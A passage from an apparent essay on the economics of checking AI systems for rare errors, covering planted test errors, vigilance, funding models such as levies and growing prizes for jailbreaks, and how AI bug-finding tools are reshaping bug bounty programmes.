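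When all the planted targets were of one letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often and didn't examine more shapes overall, which may explain why the improvement was so specific. If a developer planted only invented court cases in legal briefs, lawyers might get better at catching those but no better at noticing when a brief misdescribes a real case.

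Planted errors also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from a European airport. After the researchers corrected for how they had picked the images, 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the planted threats, but they might catch fewer real ones, which a terrorist would try to hide.

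Tiredness may weaken checking less than the rarity of errors does, at least among experts. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* examined the mammograms of more than a million women, and screening found cancer in 0.82% of them. Specialists' detection rates did not fall as they read 200 women's mammograms without a break. But they were trained doctors who knew to expect several cancers in every thousand women. Someone supervising an AI agent may go months without seeing a serious failure, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that automation leaves people least prepared for such rare events.

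### Where steady money could come from

The average cost of finding one error is c / (e × d), where c is the cost of a check, e is the error rate and d is the chance that a check detects an error. If a check costs $200, the error rate is 0.1% and the chance of detection is 50%, finding one error costs $400,000 on average. Changing the source of the money doesn't reduce this cost, but it changes who pays for the searches that find nothing.

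| Source | Who pays for fruitless searches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retainer | Whoever hires the checker | The checker can do little and still collect the fee |
| Levy on developers | Developers, in proportion to their revenue or output | It needs a law or an agreement across the industry |
| Public grant | Taxpayers | A government can cut it |
| Growing prize | The hunters, until one of them wins | Someone who finds a fault early may wait |

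A retainer, a regular fee for being available, is the simplest of these. It has the same problem as an auditor's fee, which stays the same whatever the audit finds. Adding a bonus for each error found helps, as in the ERROR programme, and planted errors could show whether the checker is looking. If a checker misses nine planted errors out of ten, the client can hire someone else. But a developer could also drop a checker who finds too much, so an outside body should decide on renewals.

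A levy of 0.01% on Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 would have raised about $1.7 million, enough for roughly 8,500 checks at $200 each. If somebody else distributed the money, developers couldn't punish a particular critic by withholding payment. But steady funding doesn't guarantee good checking. A levy on listed companies funded the German regulator's accounting enforcement, which still missed the fraud at Wirecard.

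Public grants make the most sense for work that helps every checker, such as a free and complete database of court decisions. If the database cut the cost of checking a citation from $100 to $1, it would help a bounty hunter as much as multiplying the reward by 100. Grants could also pay people to search for harms that no developer has listed in its bounty rules. But a government may have its own reasons to avoid embarrassing a developer, especially one it wants to win a race with another country.

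A prize that grows until someone claims it adjusts automatically as errors become rarer. Suppose a developer offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak and adds $5,000 every month. As the safeguards improve, the prize keeps rising until it is enough to make someone search, and outsiders can judge roughly how hard the model is to break by how long the prize has gone unclaimed. But someone who already has a jailbreak would gain by waiting a month if the chance of a rival claiming the prize first were below about 9%, and the fault would stay open during that month. The developer could reduce this temptation by adding money more slowly.

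### What AI hunters change

If an AI system can do the $200 check for $2, checking for accidental errors covers its costs at error rates down to 0.04% instead of 4%. In the inspection game, the share of lies would also fall to a hundredth of its old level. Checkers using automated searches could therefore stay in business when errors are too rare for checking by hand to be profitable.

In software, at least, AI is finding many more flaws. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its products in March 2026 and 966 in September, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program*, which links the increase to Anthropic's Mythos model. Some of these flaws may have been in the code for years, so the monthly total could drop once Microsoft clears the backlog.

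Most of the benefit may go to companies that search their own products. Google says one of its teams used its bug-finding model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to find serious flaws in public programming interfaces and another flaw in a sensitive Google service within two hours. A company that runs such a tool on every change to its code leaves outside hunters only the flaws the tool missed. The company also knows how its code should behave, so it can confirm a suspected flaw more easily.

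Bounties for outsiders are already falling. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, cut its public bounties by at least half in July 2026. A critical flaw now earns $10,000 instead of $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and a minor one earns $250 instead of at least $617. Members of an invitation-only group still get $30,000 or more for a critical flaw. A bounty hunter can qualify for the group by reporting, for example, one critical flaw or seven minor ones.

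GitHub said it wanted to reduce noise, so the cuts don't prove that flaws have become cheaper to find. According to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, Google was more explicit about AI in April, when it shifted some rewards towards types of flaw that are still difficult for AI tools. This makes sense for a company that can find the easy flaws itself, but not for a volunteer project that can't afford to run the tools.

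Lower rewards don't necessarily drive bounty hunters away. If new tools cut the cost of a search by 90% and the reward falls by half, checking still pays at a fifth of the old error rate. Hunters who can't get the tools lose half the reward with no savings to offset it.

The cost of judging reports and fixing flaws has not fallen as much. On 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products until the end of the year, because most of the automated submissions were invalid. Even a valid report may not lead to a proper repair. TechRadar reports that in a test by researchers at the security company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written fixes left at least one way to exploit the flaw. If a company can fix only 100 flaws a month, paying hunters to find 1,000 mostly adds to a list of unfixed flaws that would help attackers.

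AI hunters may also depend on the companies they are checking. Google at first offered its specialised model only to governments and trusted partners. In Google's tests, which nobody has independently verified, that model found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The standard version found 47, so a hunter without special access would have been only slightly worse off. But Google controls access to both models, and any developer could raise its prices or ban hunters who embarrass it.

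If bounty hunters all rely on one developer's model, they may also all miss the same faults. Ten hunters who each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fault will almost certainly find it. If all ten use the same model and it tends to miss that fault, none of them may find it, however large the reward. Hunters who run a model on their own computers can't be cut off from it, though it might find somewhat fewer flaws. Public grants or a levy could pay for the computing.
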